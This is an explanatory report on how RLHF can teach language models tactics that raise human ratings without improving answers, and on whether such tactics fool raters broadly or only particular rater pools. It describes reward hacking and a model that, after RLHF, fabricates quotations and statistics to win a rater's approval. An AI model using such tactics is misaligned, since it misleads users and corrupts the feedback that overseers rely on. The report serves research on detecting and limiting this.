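# Whether tactics learned from human feedback fool raters in general or only particular groups of raters

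## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to fool a rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where people can easily recognise a good answer but cannot easily write down a rule for one. The training strengthens any habit that raises ratings, including habits that do not make the answers better, such as agreeing with the user, writing at length or arguing persuasively for something false. This report calls such habits learned tactics, a term that does not imply intent.

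For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether, according to a long passage, redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose the second answer. Before RLHF, it defended this answer with a muddled argument about subscription income. After RLHF, it used what looked like quotations from economic studies, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were real, it would not support the model's answer, because the figures concern national economies, not publishers' income. The rater, who had three minutes to decide, wrote "Agree!" and gave the statistics as the reason.

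A rater is anyone who scores or compares model answers, and a rater pool is a group that one organisation recruits, instructs and pays in the same way, such as a contractor's staff or the users of a single site. A tactic learned from one pool's ratings may not fool people who have different expertise, live in another country or have no time limit. The smoothing hypothesis is that averaging over many noisy raters leaves only tactics that work on most people. The rival pool-specific hypothesis is that tactics exploit what the raters in one pool have in common. A developer can catch a tactic that works on only one group by showing the answers to other people, but this check fails if the tactic works on nearly everyone.

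### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with people comparing a model's answers. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn.

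Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second language model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two answers into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the gap counts. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. If the rater chose A, this pair adds 0.31 to the total, but if she chose B, it adds 1.31, and the fit pulls the scores closer together or reverses them.

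The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that people will eventually use. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

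$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has some experience. Its strength varies a good deal, and Anthropic set it so low (0.001) that its researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

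Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that requires no further training. The starting model generates n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, used n = 1,024. Raising n selects more strongly for high scores, much as longer reinforcement learning does.

In both procedures, the policy is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the raters' choices. OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did roughly every week for about five weeks, but the raters' new choices still reach the policy only through the next reward model. Training therefore strengthens a tactic if it raises the reward model's score. Whether the tactic also sways people is a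 separate question that has to be tested with people.

### Liking an answer and being misled by it

A rater can favour an answer because she likes it or because she is mistaken about it. A preference for a long or short answer can be a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines pairs of answers on which raters disagreed. In one pair, a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. A rater who wants the considerations laid out will choose the long reply, and one who wants a quick answer will choose the short one, without either being mistaken. If most people preferred long answers, a model that wrote at length would be pleasing them, and calling this deception would require further evidence that the extra words made the answers no better.

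The rater who accepted the claim about publishers made an error, since the passage settled the question and contradicted the answer she approved. The false positive rate measures such errors as the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. A rater who sees 100 wrong answers and accepts 40 has a false positive rate of 40%. Wen and colleagues count an answer as accepted when the rater puts the chance that it is correct above 50%, and they compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Overall approval can rise because a model is right more often, but improved correctness can't explain a rise on these questions.

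The measure works only when somebody knows the right answer, so it suits reading comprehension and programming but is meaningless for a poem. In many cases, ratings also reflect both taste and error. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but found that they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. It is reasonable to prefer replies that give sources, but the crowdworkers were wrong to believe that these sources existed, which they could have checked by clicking the links.

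The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a single gap between what developers want and what the training reward measures. Working out who gets fooled requires dividing that gap into two parts, the difference between the truth and the raters' verdict and the difference between that verdict and the reward model's score. A tactic has fooled a person only if it exploits the first.

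### Four levels at which a tactic can work

The table sorts tactics by whose judgment they shift.

| Level | Reward model's score | A few raters in the training pool | New raters from the same pool | Raters from other pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model level | rises | unmoved | unmoved | unmoved |
| Individual level | rises | swayed | mostly unmoved | mostly unmoved |
| Pool level | rises | swayed | swayed | much less swayed |
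| General level | rises | swayed | swayed | swayed |

Anthropic's researchers found a possible example of a tactic that fools the reward model when they hand-wrote a confident explanation of how American presidential elections work. It contained errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538), yet their reward models strongly preferred it to an honest reply that the assistant did not know. The explanation might have fooled people too, but the reward models' preference is not evidence that it would. OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) directly compared a reward model's scores with human judgments. The team trained a series of policies to optimise the score more and more strongly, and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The raters' judgments of quality improved at first, then worsened while the predicted quality stayed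 high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. This is called overoptimisation, and it means that what the last policies had learned still earned high scores from the reward model but no longer worked on the raters.

A model can learn tactics that work on only a few individuals because a small share of raters often does much of the rating. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. A quirk shared by three of them could noticeably affect the reward model, although most people, even in the same pool, would not share it.

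It is harder to tell whether a tactic fools one pool of raters or raters in general, because developers tend to test a model on the same kind of people who trained it. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called this practice "perilous" because a good result shows that the model has fitted its raters, which it may have done by exploiting oddities of the labelling process. OpenAI also tested InstructGPT with contractors who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same vendors but had not taken the original screening test. Such a check can expose a tactic that works on a handful of individuals, but it is much less likely to expose one that works on everybody those vendors tend to recruit.

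The difference between fooling a particular group of raters and fooling raters in general is a matter of degree. A tactic may strongly sway the raters whose feedback trained the model and sway other groups only a little. No experiment samples people in general, so any claim about raters in general depends on how many groups have been tested.

### How often raters agree, with each other and with themselves

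The gap between these levels depends partly on how much raters differ. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the contractors whom OpenAI held out agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Expertise does not seem to raise agreement much. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with 71.4% agreement. In *AlpacaFarm*, one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, even though the team had kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed most with its own judgments.

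The wording of the question also affects how often raters agree. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which suggests that some of the disagreement over the overall verdict was about how to weigh the two.

Comparisons between pools are rarer. Anthropic's figure of about 63% is one, since it measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and hired members of the public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. These results do not clearly show that pools differ from each other more than raters within a pool do,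 but the sample is small and does not single out answers that use a learned tactic. Agreement also does not show that raters avoided being fooled, because two raters can agree when both believe a made-up statistic.

Two raters may disagree because they consistently apply different standards, or because each is inconsistent and would judge the same answers differently on another day. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds forced choice as a third source. When raters find both options reasonable but have to pick one, their choices vary for reasons other than carelessness or firm preference.

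Where researchers have measured it, raters often reverse their own choices when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time (73.9% where they had first felt strongly, 58.6% where the preference was slight). Suppose a rater has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p, independently each time. She picks the same side twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Two different raters who shared every favourite and each picked it 80% of the time would also agree 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement in the well-known datasets could therefore arise among people with no lasting differences. However, ten people are too few to rely on, and their task was different from the one in those datasets.

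Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that most disagreement between raters comes from individual taste, and much less from error. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets with several raters per pair, they found conflicting preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. They read samples of these conflicts and traced over 75% of them to things like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. Their reading shows that the raters had sensible grounds to disagree, but only repeated ratings could show whether the same rater would have taken the same side a week later.

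Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that repeated ratings can show when a rater is inconsistent, but not when raters consistently interpret a question differently. They found one rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which a repeat test easily catches. But if one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every consistency check, and the difference will only show when their ratings are compared with each other. Inconsistent raters can also skew the results. In a dataset of harm judgments, the less consistent half of the raters scored content as less harmful by about 13 points out of 100, a bias that averaging does not remove.

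Standard reward modelling cannot distinguish between these situations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that it treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. The available datasets also do not reliably record which rater made which choice. In the earlier example with a score gap of 1, raters chose A 73 times in 100. Every rater might pick A about three times in four, or 73 raters might always pick A and 27 always pick B. The Bradley–Terry fit produces the same gap either way. If A wins votes through a learned tactic, the tactic may sway every rater somewhat, or most raters completely and the rest not at all, but the policy trains against the same score.

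## The argument that averaging over raters leaves only broadly effective tactics

The smoothing hypothesis still needs testing, and no published work appears to defend it under that name. In its strongest form, the argument is that a reward model trained on many people's ratings ends up close to their average verdict, because it does not learn who made which choice. A trick that works on most raters moves this average far more than one that works on one rater in fifty. The policy trains on the reward model's score, so training mainly strengthens the tricks that work on most people.

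### What kind of average a reward model learns

According to *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for differences in how raters use a scale, a reward model fitted to pooled choices describes an average rater who matches no actual person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which average this is. Assuming unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers, they proved that the fitted scores put answers in the order of their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the set 𝒜 of possible answers:

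$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

The theorem favours the smoothing hypothesis, because a Borda count depends on how many comparisons an answer wins and not on how strongly raters prefer it. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0 to every rater. The same answer in a confident tone is worth 1 to every rater, and the same answer with an obscure quotation instead is worth 100 to one rater in fifty and 0 to the rest. The answer with the quotation has the highest average worth, at 2. But when raters compare the three in pairs and settle ties at random, the confident answer wins 99% of its comparisons and the answer with the quotation wins only 26.5%. A reward model that fits these choices ranks the confident answer first.

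Averaging also favours the majority of raters over everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. So the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. A tactic that survives averaging has therefore worked on most of the raters, but it may not work on most people.

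### How much a narrow tactic can still gain

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tactic that works on only a few raters raises an answer's score only slightly. Suppose two answers are equally good, one of them uses a tactic, and raters who do not respond to the tactic choose at random. If the tactic always persuades one rater in fifty, its answer wins 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 51% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. A tactic that raises every rater's chance of choosing the answer from 50% to 60% produces a gap of ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, about ten times as large.

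Training still rewards a small gain, though, and a policy can use both tactics in one answer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that the policy that best balances score against drift from the starting model reweights that model's answers exponentially by score. With a drift penalty of strength β, a score advantage of g multiplies an answer's odds by e^(g/β). *AlpacaFarm* used β = 0.02 when training on human choices. There, an advantage of 0.04 would multiply the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, so a tactic that works on 2% of raters could become several times more common.

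Actual training stops well short of this ideal. The *AlpacaFarm* policies performed best after only 40 to 80 training steps, and in a short run, tactics that produce large gains should appear sooner than those that produce small ones. Averaging makes broad tactics appear earlier and gives them a larger final share, but it does not by itself eliminate narrow ones.

### An illustration with invented numbers

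A simple model can illustrate how much of a tactic's effect should carry over to new people, though its numbers are not measurements. Suppose each tactic's effect on a rater is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part, which differs from rater to rater. Both parts are normally distributed with mean zero. The shared part has variance S across tactics, and the individual part has variance I.

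Averaging over n raters leaves the shared part as it is and cuts the variance of the individual part to I/n. The average effect therefore has variance S + I/n. A new person brings an individual part of her own, which is zero on average, so only the shared part carries over to her. For normal variables, the expected shared part is a fixed fraction of the observed average:

$$\frac{S}{S + I/n}$$

If training selects the tactic with the highest average effect over n raters, this fraction is the expected share of that effect that carries over. With S = 0.09 and I = 1, a typical individual effect is about three times as large as a typical shared one, and the share is 8% for one rater and 78% for forty. The table also gives the effect sizes if training picks the best of 1,000 tactics, which on average lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

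| Raters (n) | Winning tactic's average effect on these raters | Expected effect on new people | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 47% |
| 40 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 78% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 95% |

In this model, going from one rater to forty cuts the winning tactic's apparent effect to about a third but triples its effect on people who had no part in the training. With a single rater, most of the apparent effect comes from that person's quirks.

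The result depends heavily on the assumed variances. If S were 0.01, only 29% of the effect would carry over from forty raters. The effective n can also be much smaller than the number of raters hired. When raters contribute unequal shares of the data, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/n. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied 80% of the data. Those 20 alone would add at least 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to this sum, making the whole pool equivalent to at most 31 raters with equal shares, however many others took part.

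Only raters who have seen a tactic count towards n, so if a phrase occurs in ten comparisons, at most ten people have judged it. The formula also treats the raters as a random sample of all people, so any way in which the whole pool differs from other people would wrongly count as shared by everyone.

### A comparison with randomised smoothing

The hypothesis resembles a defence for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture with a change too small for people to notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, and returned the most common label. The large random changes outweigh the attacker's small one, much as a crowd of raters might outweigh one person's quirk.

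This method comes with a guarantee. Suppose there are two possible labels and the classifier gives the more common one to a noisy copy with probability p. Then no alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed correct labels for 49% of pictures against any alteration smaller than 0.5, roughly enough to change a single pixel by half its range.

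This guarantee does not extend to RLHF. Cohen and colleagues added noise of their choosing to the input of a fixed classifier. In RLHF, the judge varies while the answer stays fixed, and nobody knows the distribution of judges. The guarantee also covers only small changes to an image, whereas a policy can rewrite an entire answer.

Another of their results is a better guide to what averaging can do. If a classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, smoothing changes none of its decisions. Smoothing cancels errors that point in different directions but doesn't remove a bias that is the same everywhere. So if all raters favour confident answers, averaging over them will preserve that bias.

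### Noise also makes the reward model worse

The main objection to the smoothing hypothesis is that noisy ratings also damage the reward model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, and someone flips a random 25% of the labels. A then wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the recorded choices, so its lead over an even split falls from 20 percentage points to 10. It now takes about 96 comparisons instead of 21 to establish that lead by a margin of two standard errors. With limited data, the reward model will get more rankings wrong, and the policy can exploit scores that don't reflect any rater's preference.

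*AlpacaFarm* found early evidence of this in 2023. It used 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003) with different prompts, including one that asked for a preference for long answers and another for short ones. It also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate people's inconsistency. As training optimised policies harder against the resulting reward model, they improved up to a point and then got worse. The same happened with labels from human crowdworkers. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels, without flips, there was no such decline.

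The noise also affected how people judged the trained models. Human raters preferred the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels to Davinci003 43% of the time, about the same as the model before RLHF (44%). The policy trained on plain GPT-4 labels reached 50%, and the one trained on real human choices reached 55%, even though the crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4. By the team's measure, a single label differed from the majority verdict 35% of the time for the crowdworkers and 10% of the time for GPT-4. Because human raters also judged the final test, noisy human labels were more useful for training than consistent GPT-4 labels that reflected slightly different preferences.

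Later experiments confirm that noise worsens overoptimisation, but it is not the only cause. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. As they raised n in best-of-n sampling, true quality tended to peak and then fall. The fall was larger with flipped labels and with less data, but it could also happen with clean labels. They liken it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. The illustration above cannot reproduce such a fall, because it assumes that a tactic with a higher average always has a higher expected effect on new people.

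Averaging several reward models does not fully solve the problem either. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. With 25% of the labels flipped, best-of-n sampling on the mean of the five scores still overoptimised. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, prevented this.

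One model can dominate a mean of scores because its score has no upper limit. If four models give an answer 0 and the fifth gives it 10, its mean of 2 beats that of an answer that all five score 1. A rater who picks one of two answers cannot distort an average this way, so the experiment is weaker evidence against the smoothing hypothesis than it first appears.

### Whether the noise averages out

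A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the objection conflates differences between raters with inconsistency within each rater. *AlpacaFarm* tested these separately with best-of-n sampling. With the 13 annotators and no flipped labels, quality kept rising as n grew. Overoptimisation seemed to appear when flips were added to the labels of a single GPT-4 prompt, and it was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced it. The smoothing hypothesis relies on differences between raters, and in this experiment these differences alone did not visibly cause overoptimisation. However, the 13 annotators were all variants of three language models and may differ less than people do.

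Random flips are also harmless in principle, given enough data. Flipping a random 25% of labels moves every preference halfway towards 50%, which shrinks the differences between Borda counts without changing their order. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how quality depends on the amount of data. They treat reward optimisation as choosing among normally distributed quantities using noisy comparisons, which is close to the illustration above. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the comparisons in place of human raters, and much smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of them.

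The best quality the smaller models could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. The number could be large, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Im and Li (2025) as also finding that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data is well structured.

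The illustration can accommodate this kind of noise. Suppose each comparison adds a random error with variance E, and the raters have met the tactic in m comparisons altogether. The share that carries over becomes

$$\frac{S}{S + I/n + E/m}$$

For E = 4, the share drops from 78% to 42% when forty raters each make one comparison, and returns to 78% when each makes a hundred. Asking the same people more often removes the noise, but reducing the influence of their individual quirks requires more people.

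This reply assumes that errors are random and equally common everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns. Uneven errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters prefer answer A to a plain answer 70% of the time and answer B to the plain answer 65% of the time. If a quarter of A's comparisons have their labels flipped and none of B's do, A's measured rate drops to 60%, below B's 65%, and more data with the same error rates will not correct this.

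Human errors do seem to lean in particular directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters were more lenient in a set of harm judgments, where removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out such raters in advance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also raises the possibility that working conditions shift many raters' judgments together. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not cancel such a shift.

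Label noise also does harm at the scale of current datasets. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of safety preferences and used them to train two policies. Every noise-correction method it tested produced safer policies than training on the uncorrected labels. For one policy, the paper's own method raised the score on one safety benchmark from 0.287 to about 0.52.

A habit that exploits random errors in the reward model sways nobody, not even the raters who supplied the training data. Because habits that only exploit these errors also survive training, noise counts against the claim that *only* broadly effective tactics survive. It is not evidence that the effectiveness of tactics that do sway people varies with the audience.

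A developer might try to reduce the noise by keeping only the comparisons on which raters agreed. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this on data from OpenAI's summarisation project. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a range of agreement, and one selected at random. The set with a range of agreement gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave the slowest improvement. The high-agreement model's scores matched experts' ratings of factual consistency better than the range-of-agreement model's scores did (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), but matched their ratings of coherence less well (0.35 against 0.54).

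Gooding and Mansoor argue that raters agree most when one answer is clearly better. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest. A tactic is most likely to decide the outcome when two answers are otherwise close, so keeping only the comparisons raters agree on would discard many of those from which a reward model could learn the tactic. It would also discard much of what the reward model needs to judge coherence.

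## The argument that tactics fit the pool or the reward model that trained them

Averaging over raters does not remove a bias that they all share. Raters in the same pool read the same instructions, earn the same rate, work under the same time limit and often share a language, level of education or culture. The pool-specific hypothesis is that training produces tactics that exploit these shared features and therefore lose much of their effect on people from other pools.

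The made-up statistics about open-access journals show how this could happen. A precise figure with a researcher's name attached is hard to refute in three minutes, and a thousand more raters with the same limit would have the same difficulty. A reader with more time could find the lines in the passage that contradict the answer. Paying raters a fixed sum per task can have a similar effect, because they earn more per hour by deciding quickly, which favours answers that look good at a glance.

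Psychology gives a further reason to expect raters in the same pool to be affected in similar ways. Ghafouri and colleagues review research in which people formed preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question made prominent. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. If raters form their verdicts this way, those verdicts depend partly on the wording of the task and the layout of the screen, which are the same for everyone in the pool.

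Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 100 people's scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful various requests were. When the same person scored two requests that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a reworded version. However, the 16.7% includes changes in either direction. The pool-specific hypothesis holds only if some wordings move most raters' scores the same way, since changes in random directions would average out.

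### A ceiling that more raters cannot raise

The earlier illustration, with its shared part (variance S) and individual part (variance I), left out anything that the members of one pool share with each other but not with outsiders. Suppose each tactic also has a pool part, which is the same for everyone in a pool, differs from pool to pool and has variance G. Averaging over n raters from one pool shrinks only the individual part. A new rater from the same pool responds to both the shared part and the pool part, so the expected fraction of the tactic's effect that carries over to her is

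$$\frac{S + G}{S + G + I/n}$$

A rater from another pool responds only to the shared part, and for her the fraction is

$$\frac{S}{S + G + I/n}$$

With S = G = 0.09, I = 1 and n = 40, the denominator is 0.205. About 88% of the effect (0.18/0.205) remains on new raters from the training pool, and about 44% (0.09/0.205) remains on raters from a new pool.

| Raters who supplied the training data | Share kept by new raters from the training pools | Share kept by a new pool |
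|---|---|---|
| 10 from one pool | 64% | 32% |
| 40 from one pool | 88% | 44% |
| 200 from one pool | 97% | 49% |
| Unlimited number from one pool | 100% | 50% |
| 10 from each of four pools | 82% | 65% |

With one training pool, adding raters can't raise the share of a tactic's effect that carries over to a new pool above S/(S + G), which is 50% here. That fraction is also the transfer ratio, a tactic's effect on a new pool divided by its effect on new raters from the training pool. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of raters, n, so hiring more raters of the same kind makes a tactic more reliable within the pool but doesn't increase its effect outside the pool relative to its effect inside.

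Recruiting from several pools does raise the ceiling and make the surviving tactics more general, because it averages over pool parts as well as individual ones. Drawing forty raters from four pools cuts the variance of the pool part to a quarter. If training picks the best of 1,000 tactics, as before, the winner's expected effect on outsiders rises from 0.64 to 0.79.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for people predicting how a group would judge something. If each person's error has variance V and any two errors have correlation γ, the variance of the average error never falls below γV, however many people take part. The paper calls this limit a "sociological floor".

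### Measured differences between groups of raters

The value of G in the illustration is invented, and the pool-specific hypothesis matters only if the real value is large. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and score the replies. The models' ranking varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States.

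Some of these moves may be due to chance. Rankings from random samples of 100 participants were also noisy, and the top ten models differed little. Individual raters were inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues identified PRISM raters who had scored two very similar exchanges, and in 20% of cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a test that resembles training on one pool and deploying to another. They drew 100 people at random from one group (men, white participants, or people aged 45 or over), used their ratings to pick the best model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In both the British and the American samples, models picked by one group tended to suit people outside it less well. In the American data, 100 white participants picked models that suited the population as a whole better, but non-white participants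 worse, than those picked by 100 representative participants. This is evidence that people's overall preferences depend partly on the pool they belong to, but it does not show that the favoured models had fooled anyone.

A comparison with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on models' answers, supports the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to both datasets and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some open models did much better. The two pools differ in who took part and why, but this may explain only part of the gap, because they also asked about different things. Arena users brought more programming and practical tasks, while PRISM participants asked more about controversies and values.

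MultiPref is better suited to a direct comparison, because two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the dataset, which it reports as 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, to study how strongly people prefer one answer. It trains on one randomly chosen judgment of the four and tests against the majority. *Diverging Preferences*, which reports conflicting judgments in 39% of pairs, also treats a conflict between two experts the same as one between an expert and a crowdworker. Neither analysis measures how far the two groups differ, although the dataset's design would allow it.

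In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, or a balance between them. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell towards each extreme. This suggests that much of the variation is between individuals in the same country, though the paper does not report how much lies between countries.

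The same study gives reason to think that ordinary preference data understate the differences between pools. When 21 models answered the requests in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. Raters who would disagree about a religious reply cannot show that disagreement if no reply is religious. They also cannot reward a tactic that never appears in the replies they compare, however well it would work on them.

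To fill this gap, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected a dataset, Community Alignment, using sets of replies that a model wrote to express diverse values. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, each prompt has only one rater, so regional differences are hard to separate from individual ones. The shared prompts in Community Alignment would let researchers estimate individual and national differences separately.

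### Evidence that demographic differences are small

Other studies suggest that background has little effect on people's choices. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters to choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to her team that she fears layoffs. Ten raters judged each of 2,262 dilemmas. The researchers calculated how often each group of raters chose the action that expressed a given trait.

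These rates varied little between groups of raters. Raters from England and the United States both chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time and the more assertive one 49% of the time. The two countries differed most on emotion regulation, by four percentage points. Men and women never differed by more than two points. The youngest raters chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, while the other age groups chose it 41% or 42% of the time.

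Equal averages can hide disagreement, though. Two groups could each favour the empathetic action in 42% of dilemmas but disagree on up to 84% of dilemmas, if they favoured it in different ones. The raters also came mostly from two English-speaking countries, and they judged courses of action, not a model's answers.

A more important limitation is that all 550 raters followed the same instructions. They differed in nationality, age and gender, but for this question they were a single pool, so the study could not detect an effect of instructions, pay or deadlines. The same applies to *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), in which people labelled social media posts about American elections. The significant associations between the labels and education or place of residence were at most about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts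 and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also suggests that in some datasets individual preferences account for more of the variation than group membership does.

These results count against the hypothesis that tactics fit a particular pool because of who its raters are, such as their nationality. The tactics may still fit the conditions the raters worked under, such as the three-minute limit.

### Contested answers and reward-model error

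Disagreement within a pool can also shape a tactic. Suppose technical jargon impresses 60% of raters in one pool and puts off the other 40%, while the reverse holds in a second pool. A reward model that matched the first pool's choices exactly would score the jargon-filled answer about 0.41 higher than the alternative. But developers often train on the majority verdict. With five raters per pair, the majority favours jargon 68% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77. With very many raters, the majority would favour jargon almost every time. A policy would learn to use jargon from the first pool's verdicts and to avoid it from the second's.

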